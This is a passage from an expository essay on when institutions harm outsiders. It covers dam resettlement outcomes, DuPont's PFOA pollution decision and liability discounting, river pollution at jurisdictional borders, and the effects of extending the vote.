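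These gains are real evidence that some displaced people recover. But 2003 is a low starting point. It corresponds to the year when the family in the opening example earned 60, so the gains include recovery of any income lost in the move. Rural incomes across China also nearly doubled, after inflation, in those eight years. A resettled family whose income doubled would therefore only have kept pace with other rural families, without making up for what it had lost. *Following resettled people over time* (2017), which draws on longitudinal research at the same dam, lists the choice of a control group and the timing of surveys among the pitfalls of such research.

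People who left farms for towns had lower incomes and less secure food supplies than those who moved from one farm to another. Relocation also harmed people's mental well-being, even though it had no significant effect on most people's jobs or incomes and relocated people ended up with more land on average. They were also more likely to be in debt and had less access to schools, either of which might explain the distress.

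Other research covers the region instead of the migrants. According to a 2025 estimate, the project raised GDP per person in the affected counties by 9.1%. Even if the dam helped the local economy that much, the people it moved may not have benefited. GDP counts a new factory's output whether it employs resettled farmers or engineers from another province, and much of the income may go to owners who live elsewhere.

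Average output per person can even rise when nobody is better off. If a county's 100 people produce 100 units, and ten poor farmers who produce 5 of those units have to leave, the remaining 90 people produce 95, and output per person rises by 5.6%. This effect is probably smaller at Three Gorges than it could have been, because most displaced people stayed within their own county. But Zhang found that the flooded counties had lost manufacturing jobs by 2005, so any regional gain must have come later or from other industries.

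One of the studies published in 2026 has an author employed by a company that builds dams. This is a reason to want the data published and to give more weight to results that researchers without a stake have repeated, though it doesn't prove the study is wrong.

### What the better outcomes had in common

Some projects did restore or improve people's lives. Scudder's survey recorded several features of the institutions in charge, so these projects can be compared with the rest. In the table, a case is good if living standards improved or were restored.

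| Feature of the project | Cases | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Major lack of staff capacity | 27 | 0 |
| One authority responsible for resettlement | 8 | 5 |
| Responsibility shared among several bodies | 18 | 0 |
| Commitment to resettlement only because donors demanded it | 2 | 0 |

The contrast between single and shared responsibility is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few cases. All five good outcomes in those 26 cases were among the eight with a single authority, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,200 if it made no difference who was in charge. It might matter because when a power company builds the houses, a provincial department finds the land and a ministry pays for the wells, each can blame the others for a village without water, while a single authority has no one else to blame. Still, the table leaves out 18 of the 44 cases, including three of the eight successes,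 so it doesn't show how those three were run.

The result for staff is even more lopsided. All eight good outcomes were among the 17 cases with no recorded major staff shortage. The other nine of those cases turned out badly. This suggests that competent staff are necessary, or close to it, but not enough.

By contrast, we can learn almost nothing from the two projects that answered only to donors. Of the 44 cases, 36 failed, so there is about a two-in-three chance that any two picked at random both failed.

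Causation may also run the other way. A failing resettlement produces complaints, lawsuits and repairs, which can make a reasonable number of staff look inadequate. Governments may also bring in extra agencies because the first one is failing. The use of a single coder makes this harder to rule out, since someone who has just read about hungry families in half-built houses is likely to conclude that the agency lacked capacity. It may also be that governments that take resettlement seriously tend to hire good staff and put one office in charge. If so, putting one office in charge would achieve little in a government without that commitment.

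Outcomes in the survey did not improve significantly over time, and they were not significantly better at dams the World Bank supported. But with only eight successes, the survey could have missed a large effect. If half of the 44 projects had Bank support, that half would need seven of the eight successes for its advantage to be significant by the usual standard. Six would not be enough, even though that is three times as many as in the other half. The lack of a clear improvement is still disappointing, given how much lenders' rules changed over the period, but it does not show that the rules were useless.

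World Bank evaluators who reviewed resettlement at dams the Bank had helped finance attributed most of the difference in outcomes to the borrowing government. They judged that resettlement had succeeded in China, even at the remote Yantan dam, because officials there had a clear mandate to restore people's incomes. In India, they found that this goal was only beginning to gain acceptance. The Bank was grading its own projects and had an interest in placing responsibility on borrowers. But if the evaluators were right about China, farmers with very little leverage over their government were protected because officials had instructions from above to restore their incomes. Officials who fail to carry out such instructions may damage their careers, so the protection depended as much on incentives as on good intentions.

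Evidence from India hints that displaced people's own leverage can matter. Under British rule, landlords collected the land tax in some districts, while farmers in others were responsible for paying it themselves. Historians and economists have linked landlord control to class conflict that still makes it harder for villagers to organize. Duflo and Pande found that a dam's effect on poverty in its own district was half as large in districts without landlords, although its effect on farm production was about the same in both. Their explanation is that people who could organize got more compensation. This explanation fits the bargaining account well, but the finding relies on the same faulty river-slope data as the rest of the poverty results, and they did not observe compensation directly. They also found no difference between districts with many tribal residents and districts with few, which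 fits the explanation poorly because tribal people have had particularly little political power.

The World Bank's evaluators complained of borrowers' "undisguised indifference" to monitoring, and said that monitoring began and ended with the Bank's involvement. A lender can make a government count families and measure their incomes while it is still paying out the loan, but resettled people may need eight years or more to recover, and the lender has often left by then.

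## Working out when harming outsiders pays: the record of corporations

A government may build a dam for votes, prestige or cheap power, and it is hard to say how much each counted. A company's reasons for harming outsiders are easier to reconstruct, because most of what it gains or loses is money. The most detailed reconstruction concerns DuPont, an American chemical company whose plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, released the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades. Lawsuits forced DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents. Roy Shapira, a law professor, and Luigi Zingales, an economist, used them in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026) to work out whether polluting had made financial sense to the executives who chose it.

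### What DuPont knew by 1984

DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 to make Teflon, the coating on nonstick pans. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and a year later DuPont's own laboratory reported that PFOA killed dogs. By the end of the 1970s the company also knew that PFOA does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood, so even small amounts in drinking water could add up.

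In 1981, 3M, which supplied PFOA to DuPont, reported that the fetuses of exposed rats had developed defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had been pregnant while working with the chemical, and two had eye and nostril defects. Seven births are far too few to prove a cause, but DuPont considered a rate of one in five alarming under its own guidelines. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell regulators or the people who lived nearby.

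In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from their homes and from public fountains, and found PFOA in it. That May the heads of the company's business units met to decide what to do. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They chose the last option, and the company more than doubled production.

DuPont did not stop using PFOA until 2013. The year before, an independent panel of scientists had linked the chemical to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. About 3,500 of the 70,000 people who drank the contaminated water had one of these diseases, though some would have fallen ill anyway.

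According to a memo from the 1984 meeting, the executives thought replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk, while an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and about $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales converted these sums, along with the later costs of the pollution, into their value in 1984.

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use PFOA | about $1,100 million |
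| Health costs to the neighbors | at least $369 million |
| Known fines and settlements up to 2017 | about $100 million |
| Incinerating the waste | $18.8 million |

The health figure covers only the six diseases and the 70,000 people nearest the plant, and it excludes environmental damage. Even so, it is about twenty times the cost of the incinerator. Burning the waste would have been worthwhile even if it had prevented only a tenth of the harm. The usefulness of Teflon is no defense of the decision, because DuPont could have burned the waste and kept making it.

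At a trial in 2017, DuPont argued that it had rejected incineration to protect the neighbors, because burning PFOA might release another toxic chemical. In an earlier version of their article, Shapira and Zingales (2017) reply that the company's records from the time list cost as a reason, and that its engineers had drawn up detailed plans to prevent that release.

### How delay makes harm cheaper

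A company that cares only about money will harm outsiders when

cost of prevention > probability of having to pay × liability ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*,

where *t* is the number of years before it pays and *r* is the discount rate, roughly the yearly return it could earn on the money in the meantime.

Suppose that preventing pollution would cost a company 20, the eventual liability would be 1,000 and the discount rate is 8%. If the liability comes due in 30 years, the company can cover it by setting aside 99 today, so polluting is cheaper if the chance of having to pay is below about 20%. If it comes due in five years, the company must set aside 681, and the threshold falls to about 3%.

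| Years until payment | Liability in today's money | Polluting pays if the chance of paying is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 681 | 2.9% |
| 15 | 315 | 6.3% |
| 30 | 99 | 20.1% |

DuPont's numbers are close to those in the last row. In 2005 it paid $107 million to settle a class action over drinking water, agreed to fund a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million, and paid the federal government $16.5 million for withholding information. In 2017 it paid $670 million to settle the claims of people who had fallen ill. Discounted at 9.8% a year, these payments were worth about $100 million in 1984. The $18.8 million for the incinerator is 19% of that, so DuPont's shareholders gained from not incinerating if the chance of having to pay was below this threshold.

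Incineration was cheaper than giving up PFOA altogether. Giving it up would have cost shareholders about $1.1 billion, so polluting would have been better for them even if DuPont was certain to pay the $100 million.

The 19% is a rough figure. Shapira and Zingales describe it as the result of paying $1 billion after 33 years, but discounted at 9.8% a year, $1 billion in 2017 was worth only $46 million in 1984. The total 1984 value reaches $100 million because DuPont paid so much of the money in 2005. The $18.8 million cost also assumes that the incinerator would run forever. Closing it in 2013 would lower the cost to about $15 million and the threshold to 15%. But DuPont had already been releasing PFOA for 33 years by 1984, so an incinerator could not have removed all of its liability. If it had removed half, the threshold would double.

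The effect of delay is much larger than any of these corrections. If every payment had come ten years sooner, the liability would have been worth $255 million in 1984 and the threshold would have fallen to 7.4%. For payments 20 years sooner, Shapira and Zingales give $746 million and 2.5%. (Growth of 9.8% a year from $100 million gives about $650 million and 2.9%, which hardly changes the point.)

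Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19%, because DuPont paid only after four unlikely events. Robert Bilott, a corporate defense lawyer, took the first case because of a family connection. Company lawyers wrote candid emails without realizing that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Finally, Bilott's team used $70 million from a settlement to pay residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, which produced the health data the scientists needed. If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

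But that calculation gives only the chance of DuPont having to pay in exactly this way. An employee might have talked instead, or a regulator might have tested the water. Almost any event looks improbable once somebody lists every coincidence that led to it. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered to reduce chemical companies' penalties for reporting risks late. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Companies may have sent in some trivial ones to be safe, but they had clearly been withholding a great deal without getting caught.

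### Whether ignorance or bad governance explains the decision

Shapira and Zingales conclude that the executives knew what they were risking. According to the 1984 memo, the legal and medical departments would probably want to eliminate PFOA entirely, and the deciding issue was "one of corporate image and of corporate liability." But the executives did not know how much harm PFOA would do. The consensus reported in the same memo, which left out key findings, was that PFOA posed no health hazard at low levels of exposure. Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to hurt anyone. The executives had a strong warning, and they chose neither to act on it nor to pay for research that would have settled the matter.

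Some of the evidence that DuPont's executives expected an enormous bill is weaker than it looks, because an internal letter describing PFOA as potentially the company's biggest tort issue was written in 1992, well after the 1984 meeting. But if the executives expected a smaller bill at the time, they had even less financial reason to build the incinerator.

Shapira and Zingales use "bad governance" to mean managers serving themselves at the shareholders' expense, for example by saving money this year and leaving a larger bill to their successors. To test whether this explains DuPont's decision, they imagine a manager who cares only about shareholders and knows exactly what DuPont will eventually pay if caught. She would still refuse to build the incinerator if she thought the chance of paying was below 19%. Making DuPont's managers more loyal to its shareholders would therefore not have helped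 the neighbors.

A manager who cared only about his own bonus would have made the same choice, so the choice doesn't show that DuPont was well governed. After questioning a later chief executive under oath, Bilott thought the man had not known the worst about PFOA. Such ignorance is bad governance in the ordinary sense, even if shareholders did well out of it.

The case also fits the hypothesis that managers were indifferent to their neighbors. Health costs of $369 million are almost 20 times $18.8 million, so managers who gave their neighbors' health one-tenth of the weight they gave profits would have built the incinerator had they known the full cost, even with no chance of a lawsuit. They were much more careful with employees. The 1984 memo discussed safe exposure levels for workers and said current levels met them, but it set no level for the community. Workers were probably exposed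 to more PFOA, which is a good reason to worry about them first. But workers could also quit, and they were much more likely than the neighbors to find out what had made them ill.

### Why lawsuits, regulators and reputation all failed

Polluters normally risk lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. All three depend on someone outside the company knowing about the harm, and until the early 2000s almost nobody outside DuPont and 3M knew about the harm their pollution caused. If each deterrent failed half the time, independently of the others, all three would fail together only one time in eight. Their shared dependence on outside knowledge makes that more likely.

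The first people to sue over the pollution were the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. People with slightly higher cholesterol or a cancer that also occurs elsewhere had no comparable reason to suspect the plant. DuPont also limited the evidence they could find. In 1991 its executives turned down a request from company scientists to study PFOA's effects, deciding to "do the study after we are sued." In 1994 the company distributed an internal memo in numbered copies that recipients had to return for shredding. When a victim does sue, a company can often pay extra for a confidential settlement, which keeps other victims uninformed.

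Regulators depended on the same information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, let companies keep using existing chemicals unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held most of the evidence. DuPont referred to PFOA by several names in its reports. After the Tennants complained, a team that DuPont and the regulator jointly appointed raised the acceptable level of exposure from 1 part per billion to 150. The state official who signed an agreement with DuPont on the pollution later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry out the agreement. The EPA eventually collected $16.5 million, equal to one or two months of the profit the executives had been protecting in 1984.

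The executives had little personal reputation at stake. Of the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by the time the press took an interest in 2003, and reporters did not connect the other ten with PFOA. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, later chaired Bank of America and Shell, and both companies praised his commitment to sustainability. Research on corporate misconduct finds that companies lose a good deal of reputation when they cheat people they have contracts with, but not much when they harm third parties, who have no business to take elsewhere.

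DuPont was Parkersburg's biggest employer and almost its only important advertiser. Victims who approached local journalists found none willing to cover the story, and the local press attacked the plaintiffs and their lawyers. Members of the Tennants' church shunned them. People whose jobs depend on a polluter may have reason to side with it even when they drink the same water as its victims.

### Changing the calculation

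Shapira and Zingales doubt that larger penalties would do much by themselves. A company that faces a larger penalty has more to gain from hiding the evidence, and it cannot pay more than it is worth. They put more hope in getting information out early. They would pay insiders who report pollution a share of the penalty, as American law already does for fraud against the government. One DuPont employee later said he had kept quiet because his paycheck supported his family, and a reward of several million dollars might have changed his mind. They would also tax confidential settlements, make polluters fund research into the risks they create, and have courts assume that any documents a company destroyed were damaging to it.

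Directors would have to show that they had looked for serious risks, so they could no longer benefit from staying ignorant. Courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, had been moving toward this requirement, but in 2025 the state's legislature restricted shareholders' access to the records they would need to sue directors for failing to look. Shapira and Zingales would also require companies to prove that chemicals that never break down are safe before using them. They admit that Europe's stricter rules haven't solved the problem.

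Their proposal on interest deals directly with delay. Courts can add interest to a judgment for the years since the harm, but they often award little or none, and usually without compounding. In the invented example above, compound interest at 8% would turn a liability of 1,000 into about 10,060 after 30 years, which is worth 1,000 today. The threshold would fall from 20% back to 2%, and the company would gain nothing by stalling. But interest doesn't help if nobody ever discovers the harm or the company goes bankrupt first, so measures that expose pollution sooner would also be needed.

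### Whether other companies make the same calculation

DuPont is one case, and we know about it because the company got caught. Shapira and Zingales chose it partly because such a respected company should have been among the least likely to behave this way. The case is good evidence that this can happen, but only studies of many companies can show how often it does.

Companies can avoid paying for harm by putting it where people are unlikely to resist. Hamilton (1995), in *Testing for environmental racism*, studied where commercial hazardous waste companies in the United States planned to expand between 1987 and 1992. The neighborhoods they chose were 25% nonwhite on average, compared with 18% for neighborhoods where they planned no net expansion. Hamilton found that the likelihood of organized opposition explained the choices better than prejudice or differences in what residents would pay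 for a cleaner environment. Residents who organize raise the cost of a site at the outset, so the company can't discount that cost as it would the cost of a lawsuit 30 years away.

Prejudice may still matter. Later research with better measures of who lives near waste sites found racial disparities that remained after controlling for economic and political differences. But if companies respond even partly to the prospect of opposition, the losses from many projects are unlikely to balance out over time.

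The best test of the liability part of the rule comes from *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision that narrowed the conditions under which a parent company must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site. Courts in some regions had already taken the narrow view, so the decision changed parents' liability mainly in the others. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two sets of regions, controlling for which company owned them and which chemicals they used. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They did not measurably increase production or employment, but they made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. The effects were concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries, where the parent's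 new protection was most valuable.

This is stronger evidence about incentives than the DuPont case, because the decision presumably changed neither what the managers knew nor how much they cared. The effect is modest, though, so either most of these plants' pollution control had other causes or the old threat of liability was fairly weak. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, adding one layer to a company's hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. That figure is much larger but harder to interpret, since companies may add layers because their plants are dirty.

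Press scrutiny affects the chance that a company will have to pay for harm it causes. *Green dies in darkness?* (Jiang and Kong, 2024) found that after local newspapers closed, toxic emissions from plants in the affected counties rose by 10% compared with plants that the same firms owned elsewhere. The plants released more for each unit they produced, and the spread of online media did not make up for the lost papers. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2021) found that closures also led to more violations of environmental, consumer and securities law. It counted only penalized violations, so if regulators also miss more violations when a newspaper closes, the real increase was larger.

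The press in Parkersburg did not do this, but a newspaper that depends on one advertiser is probably not typical. Jiang and Kong also found a larger effect in communities that were more concerned about the environment, perhaps because a newspaper story does a polluter little harm if readers don't care. In *When the Press Falls Silent*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that firms were more likely to exaggerate their environmental performance after a local newspaper closed, especially large firms with good reputations.

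More than thirty American states let a company's leaders consider the interests of employees, suppliers and other stakeholders when they sell it. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2022), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined more than 100 sales to private equity firms under these laws. The leaders negotiated gains for shareholders, executives and directors, and almost nothing for anyone else. The trade publication Agenda (2020) reported that in 95% of the cases, leaders placed no limits on the buyer's freedom to fire employees. The few protections they obtained were mostly cosmetic.

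As Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge, some of those employees already had contracts that entitled them to benefits if they lost their jobs, so they could still receive something when a sale agreement didn't mention them. But legislators passed these laws because they thought such contracts were inadequate. The laws allowed the leaders to ask for more, but in most cases they had no financial reason to do so. If many of them had cared a good deal about their employees, there should be some sign of it in 100 negotiations.

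### When good relations with neighbors pay

But there is also evidence that companies profit from treating communities well. In *Spinning Gold*, Henisz, Dorobantu and Nartey studied why investors value gold-mining companies at so much less than their mines appear to be worth. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the sample was 26 mines owned by 19 listed companies between 1993 and 2008. They coded more than 50,000 events from media reports to measure how much stakeholders cooperated with or opposed each mine.

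Without this measure, investors appeared to discount the value of the mines by 72%, so that a mine worth $1 billion on paper added only $280 million to its owner's market value. Once the researchers took stakeholder relations into account, the remaining discount was between 13% and 37%. Relations with stakeholders therefore seem to account for about half to four-fifths of the gap. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a mine that is doing well can afford to be generous, and 26 mines is a small sample. Still, the difference is large enough that a mining executive who cares only about profit should take it seriously.

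How good relations raise a company's value matters more here than how much they raise it. Dorobantu, Henisz and Nartey explain in related work that good relations make delays, disruptions and demands for a larger share of the gains less likely. These are all forms of leverage, and they hurt the company quickly. A mine can't move, for example, and a blockade on its only road costs it money the same day, whereas DuPont had decades before it paid.

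Suppose a mine has one village beside its access road and another 50 kilometers downstream that drinks from the river. If there is a 30% chance that the first village will block the road, at a cost of $200 million, the company should be willing to spend up to $60 million to prevent it. The downstream village can't block anything, so the same calculation gives it nothing, even if its water is poisoned and the first village suffers only noise and dust. The company might treat both villages well to protect its reputation with lenders or the government, but then the people downstream depend on the leverage those institutions have. We can learn little about people in their position from the gold-mine results, because an index of events in the news rarely records people who can't disrupt a mine and whose troubles no journalist has noticed.

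## Giving affected people a vote: the record of states

People who live downstream of a mine may have no leverage over the company that runs it, but if they can vote, they have some over the government that licenses it. The more useful cases for measuring how much the vote protects them are those in which a border moved or a group gained the vote while most other things stayed the same. Comparing democracies with dictatorships is a poor way to measure this, because democracies are also richer on average and differ in many other ways.

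### Rivers that flow out of a jurisdiction

A mayor who lets a settlement without sewers grow upstream of the town center will get complaints from voters who use the river. If the settlement grows just above the county's downstream border, most of the sewage reaches people who vote for a different mayor. So if voters restrain officials, rivers should get dirtier as they approach a border.

The economist Hilary Sigman looked for this pattern between countries by comparing international rivers with domestic ones in *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001). Research of this kind usually measures pollution by biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), the oxygen that microbes use as they break down sewage and other waste. *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation* (Grant and Langpap, 2026) gives her published result as 40% more pollution where rivers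 leave a country. Her estimates depend on whether she accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as how strictly each one regulates polluters at home.

The United Nations data are also uneven. *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources* (Sigman 2002) notes that most of the stations on shared rivers are in Europe, and that upstream countries have a reason to report only their cleaner readings. If they do, the true effect is larger than the data show. Sigman also checked whether a downstream country can use trade as leverage. Outside the European Union, rivers were slightly cleaner when the upstream country traded more with its downstream neighbor, but the effect was small and not very robust.

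Countries treat dams similarly. *Damming the Commons* (Olmstead and Sigman, 2014) found that major dams are more common in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country.

Brazil provides a better test because it keeps redrawing its county borders. The number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000, mostly because districts broke away to form their own. After a split, the same people live along the same river, but some of those downstream can no longer vote in the upstream mayor's election. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, tracked water quality at 372 pairs of monitoring stations as borders moved. Biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), a measure of organic pollution, rose by 1.5–3% for every kilometer that the exit border, where the river leaves the county, came closer to a station. It also rose by 3% for each additional border that the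 river crossed. In a typical case, a split moved the exit border from 6 km to 3 km away and added one crossing, which together raised BOD by about 9%.

Counties do not split at random. Some districts left because of quarrels over money, and these may have been growing quickly anyway. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore compared counties that had all split, some of which ended up with a border much closer to a station than others. They did not find the pattern in the years before a split, or in mud and other signs of soil erosion, which a mayor cannot easily steer toward a neighbor. Satellite images show that the lights of riverside settlements grew slightly faster in areas that had become the downstream end of a county. Together, these results are persuasive evidence that the border itself matters.

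The remedy is less clear. Brazil has set up river basin committees in which upstream and downstream counties negotiate, but the data don't establish that these reduce pollution. Pollution rose by 2.1% per kilometer toward the border without a committee and by 0.3% with one, but the committee figures come from 23 stations and the difference is well within the margin of error. Lipscomb and Mobarak's regression table also implies nearly the same rise whether neighboring mayors belong to different parties (3.0% per kilometer) or the same one (2.9%), although they write that the border effect disappears when the parties match.

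The same thing happens without elections. Between 2002 and 2008, China merged thousands of townships, which left some factories that had been at a township's edge in the middle of a larger one. According to *The environmental and economic consequences of internalizing border spillovers*, a seminar abstract from EPIC at the University of Chicago, these factories then received smaller subsidies and paid higher taxes. Residents had no more electoral power than before, which suggests that elections are only one way to make officials look after the people they are responsible for.

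The problem also occurs in developed countries. Grant and Langpap used randomly located monitoring sites across the United States and found that dissolved oxygen, which fish need, was 3–4% lower within 50 miles of the point where a river leaves a state. State agencies took 37–39% fewer formal enforcement actions against polluters there. Each additional environmental nonprofit near a site offset about 8% of the gap, and groups based in the downstream state appeared to help at least as much as those upstream. These groups provide allied leverage because they can sue or lobby in a state where the victims cannot vote. The estimate for nonprofits is less certain than the border effect, because it assumes that places with generous donors to the arts and sports do not have cleaner rivers for other reasons.

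### Protection through a superior's targets

China's central government tried to protect people downstream without giving them any leverage. In 2005 it announced a binding national target for chemical oxygen demand (COD), another measure of waste in water, and warned that local leaders who missed their targets could receive demerits or lose their posts. Upstream provinces also became responsible for pollution that reached their neighbors, and downstream provinces could report them to Beijing.

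In *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, Kahn, Li and Zhao (2013) compared 127 monitoring stations on provincial borders with 372 others. The central government ran all of them, so provincial officials had little chance to alter the readings. Between 2004 and 2010, chemical oxygen demand (COD) fell by 4.1 milligrams per liter more at the borders than elsewhere. It fell fastest where the Communist Party secretaries on both sides were 60 or younger and could still hope for promotion. New mills in the paper industry, which discharges the most COD, also opened farther from provincial borders than before.

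Part of the difference arises because border water started out dirtier. In 2005, COD averaged 10.5 milligrams per liter at the borders and 7.0 elsewhere. The estimates imply that by 2010 it had fallen by about 4.9 (47%) at the borders and 2.5 (36%) elsewhere. If COD at the borders had also fallen by 36%, the drop would still have been 3.7, so the dirtier starting point explains about half of the extra improvement. The data also begin just one year before the policy, so nobody can check whether border pollution was already falling faster.

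Officials made less effort on pollutants that Beijing had left out of the targets. Petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol are more harmful to health than COD, but they did not fall any faster at the borders. (Dissolved oxygen rose there. Kahn and colleagues count this as more pollution, but more oxygen normally means cleaner water and would be expected when factories discharge less waste.) *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, a University of Chicago summary of research on an earlier water policy, similarly reports that local officials enforced the rules against firms that the central government tracked and let untracked firms go on polluting.

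A superior's targets can therefore protect people who have no vote, and may do so quite quickly. But the superior chooses what to measure, and a village downstream with mercury in its water had no way to get mercury added to the targets.

### What happened when people gained a vote

American women gained the vote state by state, beginning with the territory of Wyoming in 1869. By 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment extended the right nationwide, 29 of the 48 states had already granted it in full or in part. *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2006), a draft of a study published in 2008, compared death rates before and after each state's change. Child mortality fell by 8–15%. Only deaths from infectious childhood diseases, such as diphtheria and diarrhea, fell, as one would expect if the votes worked through public health. In the published version, local spending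 on public health rose by about 35%, and much of it paid for campaigns that taught families to boil milk and wash their hands.

Miller found no unusual change in child mortality just before women's suffrage laws passed, and the effect of suffrage was no different in states that the amendment forced to adopt it. Both findings are evidence against the possibility that early adopters were improving children's health anyway. The long-run effect is much harder to estimate than the immediate one, because after 1920 there were no states without women's suffrage left to compare. The effect on spending may also have faded once politicians learned that women did not vote as a bloc, which Congress did not yet know when it funded a large program for mothers and infants in 1921.

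The children had no more leverage than before, but their mothers had gained some and used it on their behalf, so this is evidence about the leverage of allies. It also helps separate incentives from information as explanations for why organizations harm people. Politicians knew before 1920 that many children were dying, so the suffrage laws probably changed their incentives more than their information, although women's groups were supplying some of both.

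A Norwegian reform from the same period had no such effect. Women with enough income or property could already vote in local elections there, and in 1910 parliament extended the right to poorer women. Falch, Strøm and Tovmo (2021), in *The effects of voting franchise extension on education policy*, compared places where this added many women to the electorate with places where it added few. More women voted, but school spending did not change systematically. One possible reason is that poor voters, though they pay little of the tax that funds schools, have other urgent uses for public money. The result doesn't contradict Miller's, since he found no change in state spending on education either. But it is a reason not to assume that new groups of voters always get more of what researchers expect them to want.

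Brazil made poor people's votes more likely to count without changing who could legally vote. Its paper ballots required voters to write a candidate's name or number, and many people who read poorly spoiled theirs by mistake. In 1998, municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters switched to electronic machines that showed the candidate's photograph. The rest switched in 2002. The economist Thomas Fujiwara (2015) compared municipalities just above and just below the cutoff, which should otherwise have been much alike. He found that the machines increased valid votes for state legislators by more than 10% of turnout, mostly among less educated people.

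Fujiwara studied the effects of these votes by comparing states where most people lived in large municipalities, which got the machines early, with states where most people got them four years later. The machines raised the share of state budgets spent on health care by 3.4 percentage points, or about a third. Mothers without schooling made more prenatal visits, and the share of their babies born underweight fell by about half a percentage point. More educated mothers saw no such change, so a general improvement in health care is an unlikely explanation. The evidence on spending and health is weaker than the evidence on ballots because it comes from fewer than 30 states, and a few unusual ones could affect the result.

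When white women in the American South gained the vote in 1920, poll taxes, literacy tests and intimidation still kept most Black people from voting. Carruthers and Wanamaker (2015), in *Municipal Housekeeping*, studied the effect on segregated schools in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina. Spending per pupil rose by 0.7% for each percentage point of the population who were white women. Black schools received some of the increase, but white schools received far more, and the ratio of Black to white spending fell by 19%. Because women gained the vote in every county at once, the researchers had to compare counties with more and fewer white women, and other differences between those counties may account for some of the effect.

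The Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended the literacy tests. Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington compared Southern states that had used the tests with those that had not, and within each group they compared counties with larger and smaller Black populations. In the states that lost their tests, turnout and state funding grew faster in counties with more Black residents. This is good evidence that state politicians responded to the new voters. It does not show how much of the money reached Black residents, because white officials still ran many of these counties and could spend it on white neighborhoods. The federal government was also forcing Southern schools to desegregate in the same years. That would have affected both groups of states, but not necessarily to the same degree, so it could explain part of the difference between them.

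### Whether democracies prevent famine

The boldest claim for voting is that it prevents famine. The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the early 1980s that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. India's last great famine killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. After independence, India remained very poor and had several severe droughts, but it had no famine on that scale. China had no elections or free press, and its famine of 1959–61 killed at least 16 million people.

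Sen gives two reasons why democracies prevent famines. A government that faces elections and an opposition has a strong incentive to stop people from starving, and a free press tells it where they are starving. Preventing a famine is also fairly cheap, since it usually threatens only a small part of the population and the government can hire them on public works so that they can buy food. But if the victims are few, their votes alone can't threaten the government, so the argument depends on other voters caring enough about them to punish it.

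Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) tested the claim about the press by studying 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. All of the states held elections, but some had many more newspaper readers than others. When food production fell by 10%, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed about 1% more public food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed about 2.3% more. Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the difference, perhaps because they report local shortages and the people affected can read them. States with more readers also differ in other ways. Besley and Burgess controlled for several of these, such as income, but could not assign newspapers at random. They also measured relief rather than lives saved.

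Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that rural China as a whole kept enough food to avoid a severe famine, yet death rates were higher in regions that produced *more* food per person. They attribute this to how the government collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, took a larger share from productive regions and could not adjust the quota when the harvest failed. The invented figures below, for two regions with the same population, show how this can starve the people who grow the most food.

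| | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota set in advance | 90 | 10 |
| Amount the region was meant to keep | 110 | 110 |
| Actual harvest, 15% lower | 170 | 102 |
| Amount left after the quota | 80 | 92 |
| Amount needed to survive | 85 | 85 |

The two regions keep 172 between them and need only 170, but people in the productive one starve.

This makes the famine partly a failure of information, since a government that knew the real harvest could have lowered the quota. But officials also had reasons to take too much. James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) found that provincial leaders one step below full membership of the party's Central Committee, who had the most to gain from pleasing Beijing, collected more excess grain than full members did. Beijing was rewarding grain deliveries in 1959, so the same kind of career incentive that later led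 officials to clean up border rivers made the famine worse.

Neither study tests what elections would have done. An opposition party or a newspaper might well have exposed the false harvest reports within months, but this is an inference from how such institutions work elsewhere.

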